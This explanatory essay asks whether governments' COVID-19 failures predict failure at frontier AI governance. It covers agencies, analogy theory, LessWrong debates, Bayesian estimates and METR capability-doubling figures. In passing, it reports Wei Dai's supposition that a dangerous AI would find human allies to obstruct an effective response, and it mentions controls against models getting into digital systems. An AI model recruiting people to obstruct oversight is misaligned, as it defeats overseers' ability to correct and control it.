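# Pandemic response and frontier AI governance: how far the comparison holds

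## Pandemic response and frontier AI governance as government tasks

Pandemic response is what governments do once an outbreak has begun: testing, tracing, restrictions, supplies, treatment, vaccination and public advice. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies make. Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, rules, licences, tests, export controls and agreements that governments use to try to manage the risks from these models. The two fields share few laws or staff. People compare them because COVID-19 is the most recent case in which nearly every government faced the same fast-moving, technically difficult danger at once, and because many people who worry about advanced AI watched how governments handled it.

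Some of those people were choosing between two ways to reduce the risks from AI: technical safety research, which tries to make the models themselves safe, and policy work, which helps only if governments act reasonably well. If governments handled the pandemic badly, and if that predicts how they will handle AI, policy work looks like a poorer use of a career or of a donor's money. Reviews of the pandemic offered plenty of material for this argument. CIDRAP News' *High-level group distills failures, successes of US COVID response* covers the work of the Covid Crisis Group, 34 experts who spent two years examining the American record. Their leader, the historian Philip Zelikow, spoke of a national incompetence in governance. Chatham House, a London institute for international affairs, has instead used COVID-19 to plan for a future AI crisis, alongside the financial crisis of 2007–08 and WannaCry,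 a ransomware attack that hit computers in about 100 countries in 2017.

Countries reported 7.0 million COVID-19 deaths from 2020 to 2023, according to the World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026*. Excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number that past trends would predict, reached an estimated 22.1 million over the same period, including 10.4 million in 2021. This estimate includes COVID-19 deaths that were not recorded as such and deaths from other causes, such as interrupted health care.

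### What governments had to do in 2020 and 2021

WHO declared an international emergency in January 2020, but it had no enforcement powers, and national governments had to carry out the response. They did so very differently. According to Chatham House, Sweden relied on voluntary measures, while China used mass screening and compulsory quarantine.

Governments first had to detect the virus. This required a working laboratory test, permission for laboratories to use it, enough swabs and chemicals to test large numbers of people, and staff to trace the contacts of anyone who tested positive. Before vaccines arrived, governments slowed the spread mainly by closing schools and businesses, telling people to stay at home and limiting travel. Hospitals needed masks, gowns and ventilators while other countries were trying to buy the same things. Officials had to tell the public what to do while the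 scientific evidence was still changing. Governments also helped to pay for vaccines and ordered them before anyone knew which ones would work. Regulators then had to judge the trial results, and governments had to decide who would be vaccinated first and arrange the injections.

| Task | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting cases and tracing contacts | Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC); state and local health departments | Public Health England, which the UK Health Security Agency replaced in 2021; NHS Test and Trace from May 2020 |
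| Making and running tests | CDC for the first kit, then companies and laboratories with permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Public Health England at first, then NHS, university and commercial laboratories |
| Restricting movement and contact | Governors, mayors and local health officers; the federal government at the borders | UK ministers for England; the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments for their own nations |
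| Supplying equipment | Department of Health and Human Services, which held the national stockpile; the Federal Emergency Management Agency; states buying for themselves | Department of Health and Social Care; NHS buyers |
| Advising | CDC; the White House Coronavirus Task Force | Chief medical officers; the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) |
| Developing and buying vaccines | Operation Warp Speed, a joint programme of the health and defence departments | The Vaccine Taskforce, in the business department |
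| Approving and giving vaccines | FDA for approval; states, pharmacies and clinics for the injections | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency for approval; the NHS for the injections |

In the pandemic response, "the government" was a dozen or more separate bodies in each country, which did different kinds of work. The FDA and its British counterpart mostly evaluated products that others had made. Operation Warp Speed and the Vaccine Taskforce placed orders and followed up on deliveries. The CDC tracked the disease, made the first American test kit and wrote the advice.

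### What frontier AI governance asks for

Most of the work on the AI side consists of writing, applying and enforcing requirements. Three terms come up constantly.

*Rulemaking* is the formal process by which an agency or legislature drafts, consults on and issues binding rules. In March 2026, for example, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier models. The act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services and gives it authority to make rules, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office can use this authority to draft detailed requirements for developers, take comments on them and issue them with legal force.

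*Licensing* means requiring official permission before someone does something. In February 2020, an American hospital laboratory that had built its own coronavirus test needed emergency authorization from the FDA before using it on patients.

*Export control* is a legal restriction on sending listed goods or technology abroad, and governments usually run it through licences. An American company that wants to ship a listed AI chip to a buyer in China has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, which can refuse. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) point out that chips suit this kind of control because they are physical objects from a very concentrated supply chain, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy.

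As of December 2026 the main tasks fall to these bodies:

| Task | United States | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for developers | California, New York and Illinois, by statute; the White House, by voluntary pledge | The European Commission's AI Office, under the AI Act | Existing regulators, each within its own sector |
| Testing before release | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and National Security Agency (NSA), by agreement with developers | Developers themselves; the AI Office can run its own evaluations | AI Security Institute, by agreement with developers |
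| Incident reports | State bodies, such as California's Office of Emergency Services | The AI Office | Existing regulators, such as the data-protection regulator for data breaches |
| Export controls on chips | BIS | Member states' licensing authorities, under common EU rules | Export Control Joint Unit, in the Department for Business and Trade |

The American column needs the most explaining, because binding law on frontier developers comes from the states, while the federal part depends largely on developers' consent. *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026) counts three states with frontier AI laws, built around transparency, published safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53 came first. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), it leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind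 it, because they hold most of the technical expertise, and gives public bodies powers to check what they claim. In November 2026 the state published recommendations that go much further. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists baseline standards set by the state, compulsory independent testing, a power to order an emergency shutdown, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. These proposals have no legal force yet.

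Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have signed an accord with the White House, agreeing to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also promised to set minimum internal standards for controls on their models by the end of January 2027. One purpose of those controls is to stop models from getting into digital systems in unexpected ways, according to the Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

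Federal testing of AI models is done in two places. The first is CAISSI, a centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI agreed in May 2026 to let officials evaluate new models before public release, under an arrangement the centre coordinates. The centre had its present name by October; documents from before the change call it CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 questions that Scale AI developed with the centre to measure how much a model helps a novice with chemistry that could be used for good or harm.

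The NSA, the signals-intelligence agency, is the second. President Trump gave it the role in a June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order provides for a classified process that measures how good models are at cyber operations, and the NSA's director decides which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. A clause in the same section bars reading it as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside check. Outsiders could not easily examine the voluntary scheme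 either, because officials finalised the framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

Incident reporting is the task most like disease surveillance, and California and New York have set deadlines for it. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York when that state's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a New York report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model.

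The European Union has gone furthest in putting these tasks under one binding law. Since August 2025 the AI Act has placed duties on makers of general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to makers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. These developers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers. Britain has taken the lightest approach of the three. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models, but it is a research body inside the science department and issues no permits.

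### When evidence carries over

Moving from the first of these lists to the second is an argument from analogy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects, and the source has some further feature, so the target has that feature too, or something like it. Here the source is pandemic response, the target is frontier AI governance, and the further feature is poor performance by governments. The similarities can give the conclusion strong, weak or no support, but they never make it certain.

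Counting resemblances between pandemic response and frontier AI governance is a bad way to work out how far the comparison holds. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", applied to swans, has the same logical properties as "is congruent with", applied to line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do the same, because the logical resemblance, though real, has no bearing on whether things gather.

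In the 1960s, the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test, which requires the feature someone wants to carry across to be causally connected to the features the two cases share. Suppose a health ministry runs out of masks because it let its stockpile expire. An AI regulator keeps no stockpile, so this description of the failure offers no lesson for AI. But if the stockpile expired because finance officials always cut the budgets whose benefits are furthest off, the same habit could leave an AI regulator short of staff, and the episode becomes evidence about AI governance. What carries over depends on why the failure happened, and people can disagree about the cause even if they agree on every fact about the masks.

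The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Hesse's test may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning as they did laboratory electricity. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and this attraction, but his argument was still good. The equivalent for governments would be a record of many emergencies in which states that handled one badly tended to handle the next badly.

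A disanalogy is a known difference between source and target. John Maynard Keynes called the full set of such differences the negative analogy. These differences have to be tested for relevance, just as the resemblances do. Viruses spread through bodies and AI models run on chips, but that difference alone doesn't show whether officials can write a workable rule. A handful of companies make frontier models, while almost anyone could pass on the virus, and this difference might well matter because it changes how many actors a government has to reach. The pandemic record makes AI look harder to govern than it is if a cause of failure in 2020 is missing from AI governance, and easier if AI brings an obstacle that the pandemic did not.

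Keynes had a third category, the neutral analogy, for facts about the source whose counterpart in the target nobody knows yet. Many facts about pandemic response fall into this category when the target is AI governance. For example, nobody knows how well New York will enforce its AI law, because it has not yet taken effect.

How close the comparison must be also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A fairly loose analogy is enough to justify taking seriously the idea that governments might fail at frontier AI governance, and planning for that. The two cases must be much more alike to support the conclusion that governments will probably fail and that policy work is therefore a poor bet. Someone choosing between policy work and technical research needs to know whether this stronger conclusion holds.

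## The argument from COVID-19 failures to failure on AI

Between 2020 and 2022, people worried about advanced AI developed the argument from COVID-19 to AI in posts and comments on LessWrong and related forums. They disagreed about how much the pandemic had taught them, and some of the most pessimistic had been so before it began.

### How the argument developed

Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, made an early version of this argument in *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020). "Slow takeoff" means that AI transforms the world over years rather than suddenly. Krakovna used the researcher Paul Christiano's definition, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A slow takeoff would give people time to learn from weaker AI systems, act on warning signs and agree that there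 is a problem. Krakovna argued that the world had all of these advantages with COVID-19 and mostly wasted them.

Governments had already dealt with SARS, a related virus that spread less easily, but what they learned did not carry over to a virus that people could pass on without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the epidemic spread in China, and most failed to use it. As late as March 2020, people were dismissing the virus as no worse than flu, and anyone who wanted to act before opinion settled risked looking hysterical. Krakovna expected similar trouble with AI, where the danger is less tangible. She concluded that unless institutions improve, a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one. In a later review of her post, she noted that governments had generally acted faster on the Omicron variant than on the original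 virus, which gave her some hope that they get better with practice.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, replied that he did not expect her condition to be met. He argued that competent institutions would require large reforms to democratic politics, and that so many people already work on political dysfunction that they would have found any easy fix by now. He also thought that a dangerous AI would easily find human allies to obstruct an effective response. Dai had held this view before 2020, and mainly learned from the pandemic in more detail how coordination fails. Krakovna answered that COVID-19 had changed her own assessment of AI risk only slightly.

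Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), took a much harder line. In a written conversation that MIRI dates to 14 September 2021, he and Richard Ngo, a researcher working on plans for AI governance, discussed how governments would react to advanced AI. Yudkowsky asked what way of thinking could have led anyone to predict that the FDA would respond to a major pandemic by banning hospitals from running their own tests. The best rule he had found was to expect a "flabbergasting level of incompetence", with the government doing exactly the wrong thing in some specific way that nobody can predict. He thought it more than 50% likely that any given government, such as the American or the British, would prepare for advanced AI no better than governments had prepared for pandemics before 2020 or for mortgage defaults before 2007.

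Ngo drew another lesson from the same events: governments will restrict new technologies at colossal expense to avoid even a small risk of large harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic, pointing out that the hospitals' tests were well established and the CDC's were the ones giving bad results. Ngo replied that he wasn't making a forecast, only showing that Yudkowsky had picked the pessimistic reading. He then asked what could have led anyone to forecast lockdowns of unprecedented severity in many countries. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't forecast them and had expected the virus to spread unchecked. This is a problem for his rule of expecting unpredictable blunders, which fits almost any outcome after the fact and did not help him predict the most drastic thing that governments did.

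Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, applied the argument to warning shots, which are harmful events, short of catastrophe, that show a larger danger is real. Some people hope that a warning shot from AI would make governments take the danger seriously. Posting as So8res (2022), in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much*, he recalled that in early 2021 he had advised effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, to work on pandemic policy as a practice run for AI. By October 2022 he judged that they had achieved approximately nothing, and that governments were nowhere near even a global ban on gain-of-function research, experiments that give a pathogen new or stronger properties. If a pandemic could not produce such a ban, he did not expect a warning shot to produce coordination on AI. Soares allowed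 that advisers who understand the danger might be more senior in twenty years, but he wrote that anyone who counts on this has to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than in 2021.

### The argument in premises

None of these writers set the argument out step by step. Put together, their posts come to roughly this:

1. Governments failed at COVID-19.
2. They failed because they are generally incompetent, and not because of something peculiar to pandemics.
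3. Frontier AI governance needs the same competence.
4. Conditions will be no better when governments have to act on AI than they were in 2020.

Therefore governments will probably fail at frontier AI governance.

Hardly anyone in these threads disputed that governments had failed, but "failed" can refer to opposite complaints. Krakovna and Yudkowsky had in mind governments that acted too late or got in the way of people who were trying to help. Opponents of lockdowns usually mean that governments did too much. Roger Bate, writing for the Brownstone Institute, a centre of that opposition, recalls in *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* that he once expected AI to prove manageable, as railways and electricity had. The COVID years unsettled him because he thought institutions had failed and technology had not. Anyone who generalises from government excess should expect heavy-handed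 rules for AI, rather than the near absence of rules that neglect would suggest.

Some of the supposed blunders also look more defensible on closer examination. Denmark stopped giving the AstraZeneca vaccine in 2021 because of reports of blood clots, and critics called the decision stupid. Danish officials had calculated that switching was worthwhile because other vaccines were available, and scientists now generally accept that the AstraZeneca vaccine can, rarely, cause clots. One defensible decision doesn't make up for the overall record, but it is a reason to check each item on a list of failures before generalising from the list.

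LawrenceC, commenting on Soares's post, gave reasons to doubt that AI would need the same competence or face the same conditions. Governments already know how to do some of what AI policy advocates want, such as imposing sanctions on rival countries or spending public money on computing. Effective altruists were also putting far more effort into AI policy than into pandemic policy, and advocates improve with practice. California's campaigners for more housing, for example, dealt badly with the state government and the media when they started about ten years earlier, but had since won a string of victories. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, expected governments to have years to decide about AI, whereas most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19.

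### Whether the failure was general

Most of the criticism has targeted the idea that governments are generally incompetent. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, wrote under Soares's post that he had heard only one viable counterargument, which was that a government can be competent at one thing and incompetent at another, even when the thing it does well is objectively harder. On this view, COVID-19 is a single example and not overwhelming evidence. Kokotajlo did not find this very comforting, since he put the hope of sane government behaviour on AI at perhaps 10%. He said he would find the counterargument more convincing if people could point to governments that had behaved sanely on something that looked harder than COVID-19, and he tentatively suggested the Y2K computer bug and the ban on biological weapons.

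The candidates people proposed vary a good deal in quality. The ban on biological weapons is a poor one. Carl Shulman, who joined a later conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky, said the great powers signed it without any means of verification because they didn't care much about such weapons. Kaj Sotala, another commenter on Soares's post, recalled a finding by the researcher Anders Sandberg that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons and human cloning fitted this description, as did CFCs, the ozone-damaging gases that industry could replace fairly easily. Governments and companies want advanced AI very much, so these bans are weak evidence that governments could restrain it.

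Nuclear weapons are a better example, because many states have wanted them. In the same later conversation, Ngo imagined telling a Yudkowsky of the 1930s what would happen with nuclear weapons over the next 80 years. Ngo thought he would have called the story insanely optimistic, and would have predicted that thirty years after the first bomb people could build one in the back yard, because governments weren't competent enough to stop them. Yudkowsky half agreed, and said that things had gone surprisingly well compared with the history of great powers before 1946. He added that he is this pessimistic about very few subjects other than AI. His case therefore rests mostly on AI being unusually hard to control, which is a separate argument that could be sound even if governments had handled COVID-19 well.

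Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who had seen at first hand how some governments made decisions, noted that early responses ranged from highly incompetent, as in the United States, to quite competent, as in Taiwan. He also counted Australia, Czechia, Vietnam, New Zealand and Iceland among the countries that did mostly sensible things early on. He estimated that a good early response was between one and two standard deviations better than the median. If the quality of responses followed a bell curve, between one government in six and one in forty-four would have done at least that well. Kulveit concluded that a bad response is not inevitable, since sensible ones are within human reach.

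Others in the discussion answered that the good responses might have come from advantages that will not apply to AI, such as recent experience of SARS. Kulveit agreed that SARS had helped and would be irrelevant to AI. But he thought it had also mattered how much technical capacity a country had and whether someone who understood the problem was advising politicians when they panicked, and he believed both could go better with AI. Another difficulty is that the leading AI companies are in the United States and China, so a sensible government in Iceland would have little direct control over them. Kulveit would presumably answer that most governments copy others in a new crisis, as he noted, and that one well-placed adviser to an American president could probably make the American response moderately sane.

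Kulveit's figures do not contradict the pessimists' forecast for a typical government. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff*, a post written after the acute phase of the pandemic, predicts a median response to any crisis and concludes that policy on human-level AI is useless for making it safe unless governments become far more competent. Kulveit asked whether effort could move a government from the median to the good end of the range, which is more useful to know for someone choosing a career in policy. The same post argues that people who worry about AI worry too much, because the median response also makes the worst outcomes unlikely.

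Michael Townsend, also commenting on Soares's post, suggested that a government's competence in a given field might be fairly arbitrary, with difficulty only one factor among many. In that case, it would be better to study what makes governments more or less competent than to look for the field that most resembles AI. This approach is close to Hesse's causal test for analogies.

### From an easy task to a harder one

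Soares's own argument is stronger than the four premises because he says getting a sane response to pandemics was "ridiculously easier" than getting one to AI. He argues that governments will fail at AI because they failed at this easier task.

Arguments of this kind work when the harder task requires the same abilities as the easier one. A pupil who can't add will not manage calculus, because calculus uses addition. But one who can't swim may still manage calculus, even though more people can swim. The stronger version therefore holds only if AI policy draws on the same abilities as pandemic policy and requires a higher level of them, which doesn't follow from AI being harder.

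Two commenters on Soares's post, Mau and Vaniver, argued over this. Mau thought that slowing the spread of nuclear weapons had probably been harder than banning gain-of-function research would be, since states have much stronger reasons to want a bomb. If so, governments succeeded at a harder task than the one they failed at. LawrenceC agreed about the difficulty, but pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading and could pressure the smaller states they protected. Vaniver accepted that failing at an easier task doesn't logically imply failing at a harder one, but said that failing at things that seem easy is surely evidence of being unable to do things that seem hard. Mau granted that it was some evidence, but replied that this was a much weaker claim than saying that policy probably can't deliver what is needed. Mau seems right on both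 counts. Pessimists can reasonably lower their estimate of policy's chances, but they can't work out how far to lower it from the comparison between easy and hard tasks alone.

Rob Bensinger, Soares's colleague at MIRI, defended him against a critic who thought he must have assumed governments were rational and then given up on them when they weren't. Bensinger replied that Soares thought handling AI would be harder than anything governments had ever achieved, including their better work on nuclear weapons, Y2K and tracking asteroids, and was not claiming that the pandemic proved governments never do anything right. Before placing much hope in governments, one would want clear signs that outside advocates could get at least one of them to perform better than any government ever has. COVID-19 was plausibly the closest anyone would get to a test of this before AI arrived, and in Bensinger's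 view governments did not even match their past successes. He still thought policy work was worth some effort, but he counted it as an advantage if a plan did not depend on governments behaving sanely.

Fabian Schimpf raised another objection in the comments under Soares's post. He suggested that governments did not see COVID-19 as a warning about laboratory research, because the official account was that the virus came from animals. Bensinger replied that "we're already playing in Easy Mode here" and that governments were also neglecting investment in vaccines, which protect against natural viruses as well as engineered ones.

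His defence makes the argument more careful, but it also changes what the pandemic is supposed to have tested. The question is now whether outside advocates can improve a government, and the result depends on how hard they tried. Soares wrote of a "valiant effort", but several readers asked what it had consisted of, and nobody in the discussion produced a list of campaigns. LawrenceC had observed that far more people at effective altruism conferences were interested in AI policy than in policy on biological risks. One reader who had spent the pandemic in Britain reported the opposite experience to Soares's, and concluded that influencing policy was easy and that too few people attempted it. If the advocates barely tried, their failure is weak evidence about what a large effort on AI could achieve.

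### How far the failure should move an estimate

A worked example makes it easier to see what the two sides disagree about. All the numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that before 2020 someone gives a 0.5 chance that a certain government is generally incompetent. If it is, the chance that it fails at a pandemic is 0.9. If it isn't, the chance is still 0.6, because pandemics are hard. The government then fails. By Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis after a piece of evidence, the chance of general incompetence becomes:

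(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

Suppose next that a generally incompetent government has a 0.8 chance of failing at frontier AI governance and a competent one a 0.5 chance. Before the pandemic, the estimated chance of failure on AI was 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. After a disastrous pandemic response, it is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.68, an increase of three percentage points.

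If a competent government would have had only a 0.2 chance of failing at the pandemic, and the other numbers are unchanged, the same failure raises the chance of general incompetence to 0.45 ÷ 0.55, or about 0.82, and the chance of failure on AI to about 0.75.

| Chance that a competent government fails at the pandemic | General incompetence, after the failure | AI failure, before | AI failure, after |
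|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.75 |

People in these two positions agree about AI but disagree about how hard COVID-19 was for a generally competent government. Yudkowsky talks as if such a government would have found much of it easy, since letting hospitals use tests they already had takes little skill. People who stress how new the virus was and how fast it spread are closer to 0.6.

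The variation between countries that Kulveit describes both strengthens and weakens the argument. If Taiwan and New Zealand managed a good early response, a competent government could manage one, which pulls the number down towards 0.2 and makes the American failure stronger evidence of incompetence. But the same successes are also a reason to think that fewer governments are generally incompetent in the first place.

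Even certainty that the government is generally incompetent would raise the estimate no higher than 0.8 in this example, because that is the chance of failure assigned to an incompetent government. A pessimist could object that AI is so hard that an incompetent government would fail with probability 0.95 and a competent one with probability 0.9. The estimate then starts at 0.925 and rises only to about 0.94 after the pandemic, even with the 0.2 from the second case. COVID-19 therefore adds almost nothing for someone who already thinks AI is that hard. Bensinger made much the same point when he called the pessimistic conclusion overdetermined, meaning that it hardly needed the extra evidence.

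The example assumes that COVID-19 bears on AI only through general competence. The link between the two failures could be stronger, and the pandemic more informative, than in the example if a narrower cause, such as the habit of cutting budgets whose benefits are far off, did the damage in 2020 and also operates in AI governance. Finding such a cause requires looking at particular tasks and agencies.

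### What an analogy can be used for

Researchers have examined the comparison between AI and nuclear technology much more thoroughly than the one with COVID-19. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear case. Hatz found that many uses of the analogy hold despite the large differences between the two technologies, which critics often cite when rejecting such lessons. Writers take from it a vocabulary for describing rivalry between states, warnings about approaches that failed, and examples that make ambitious proposals respectable enough to discuss. But transferring a policy directly from one field to the other requires close similarity between them. The argument in the four premises, which forecasts how governments will perform, also requires close similarity between the cases it compares.

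Hatz's account of nuclear history includes a case in which predicting future failure from past failure would have been wrong. Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, countries would have handed all dangerous nuclear activity to an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it, on one account because it saw an attempt to lock in American dominance. An observer who concluded that governments could not agree to limit nuclear weapons would have been wrong by 1968, when the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature. By then each superpower was vulnerable to the other, and both wanted to stop the weapons from spreading. The reason the plan failed is still relevant to AI, because a rival is unlikely to accept an agreement that makes the other side's lead permanent.

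## Fast and slow decisions in both fields

Governments had weeks to act on COVID-19, and many people expect them to have years to act on frontier AI. If slow decisions caused most of the damage in 2020, and slow institutions have enough time to act on AI, the pandemic record makes AI look harder to govern than it is.

### Two months against several years

Rohin Shah put this objection to Victoria Krakovna in 2020. By his count, most institutions took about two months to act, from mid-January to mid-March. He assumed this was too slow for COVID-19 but thought it was more than fast enough for AI, because he expected a gradual takeoff with several years for the important decisions. One drawback he saw was that AI probably won't push governments into a crisis mode in which they decide faster than usual, as an outbreak does. Warning signs might show that something had to change without leading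 to action against the worst risks.

Shah thought the comparison also mixed up prevention and response. People who work on AI safety hope to study failures in weaker systems and use what they learn to prevent failures in more powerful ones. He said he would be pretty pessimistic if the plan were to notice a powerful system misbehaving and then mobilise institutions in a hurry, which is roughly what governments had to do in 2020. The fair equivalent would be work that governments could have done before COVID-19 to limit the harm from an unknown future outbreak. Shah didn't know how badly they had done by that standard. He also argued that the pandemic created new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of AI misbehaviour would stay much the same. He weakened this claim after another commenter replied that governments had failed at problems everyone already understood, but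 he kept the argument about time.

Matthew Barnett, who later worked on AI forecasting, made a related point in a comment on the same post. He thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, in which a very powerful system appears after a long period when AI hardly mattered. In a slow takeoff, AI would do a great deal of paid work before the world changed drastically, and its effects would be as obvious as the effects of cars to anyone who goes outside. He therefore did not see people's doubts about the virus in February 2020 as good evidence of whether they would notice advanced AI.

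Another reader answered that there had been warnings before the virus appeared. Swine flu, bird flu and Ebola had all caused alarm in the previous two decades, and Bill Gates had been warning about a pandemic for years. Krakovna replied that the events of 2020 were the right comparison for a takeoff lasting months. For a takeoff lasting years, she thought the better comparison was how ready governments were for a coronavirus before 2020. She agreed that the economic effects of AI would be obvious, but doubted that people would conclude from them that much more powerful systems were coming. If every home had a household robot, she wrote, some owners would worry more about AI, and others would point out that their robot showed no sign of trying to take over the world.

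Krakovna's choice of comparison seems right, and it removes most of the reassurance in Shah's argument. Governments had about 17 years between SARS and COVID-19, and most of them still did not stock enough masks. Experience did not always make them act faster, either. In her later review of *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, Krakovna recalled that Britain delayed locking down against the Alpha variant because ministers did not want to "cancel Christmas", although they knew by then that early lockdowns work much better. Barnett's point still partly holds, though. A health minister in 2015 had to spend money on a disease that did not exist yet, whereas officials today can already use the technology they are responsible for regulating.

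### Delay measured in doublings

Two months and several years are hard to compare without knowing how fast each problem grows. If something doubles at a steady rate, a delay multiplies it by 2^(delay ÷ doubling time). Infections doubled about every three days in some of the worst-hit places in March 2020. At that rate, a two-week delay multiplies them by 2^(14 ÷ 3), or about 25. A two-month delay allows 20 doublings, which would turn 60 infections into about 60 million. Real outbreaks slow down long before that, as people change their behaviour and the virus runs out of new people to infect, but early growth was fast enough for a week's delay to matter a great deal.

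Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles every six months and an agency takes two years to write a rule. Two years is optimistic, as the EU AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. In two years, the measure doubles four times, a 16-fold increase. If it doubles every four months, it grows 64-fold. With a doubling time of about five months, a two-year rulemaking allows as much growth as a two-week delay did in the early pandemic.

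The best-known measure of this kind comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task that the model would complete about half the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. An AI agent that succeeds is usually several times faster than the expert. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, most of which involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. It then fits a curve relating their times to the model's success rate.

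In a January update, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 196 days over the long run and 131 days for models released since 2023.

| What grows | Doubling time | Delay | Doublings | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infections, early and unchecked | 3 days | 2 weeks | 4.7 | 25 times |
| AI time horizon, long-run trend | 196 days | 2 years | 3.7 | 13 times |
| AI time horizon, models since 2023 | 131 days | 2 years | 5.6 | 48 times |

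On the faster trend, an agency that starts drafting a rule when models can handle one-hour tasks finishes when they can handle 48-hour tasks, which is more than a working week. The timescale is years, as Shah expected, but task length doubles about as many times during a normal rulemaking as infections did during the two-week delays that did so much harm in 2020.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times behind the calculation and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons of individual models by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*,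 reported for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A regulator who tied a rule to time horizons would therefore be relying on a measure that is least reliable for the newest models.

The same proportional increase in an AI's time horizon can also be harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

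Growth in capability is also not the same as growth in harm. When infections double, deaths roughly double a few weeks later, if treatment and the mix of patients stay the same. A model with twice the time horizon may do no more damage than the last one, or far more, depending on who uses it and which safeguards it has. The 48-fold figure therefore measures how out of date a rule could be on the day it takes effect, not how many people will be harmed. Delay also matters less for a rule than for a lockdown, because a late rule can still cover the next model. The exception is a model whose developer has already published it for anyone to copy.

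Whether governments still have years to prepare is in dispute. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI development. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its automated ones. They moved their forecasts earlier after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. If they are right, a two-year rulemaking that starts in December 2026 will end after the superhuman AI researcher it was meant to prepare for has arrived.

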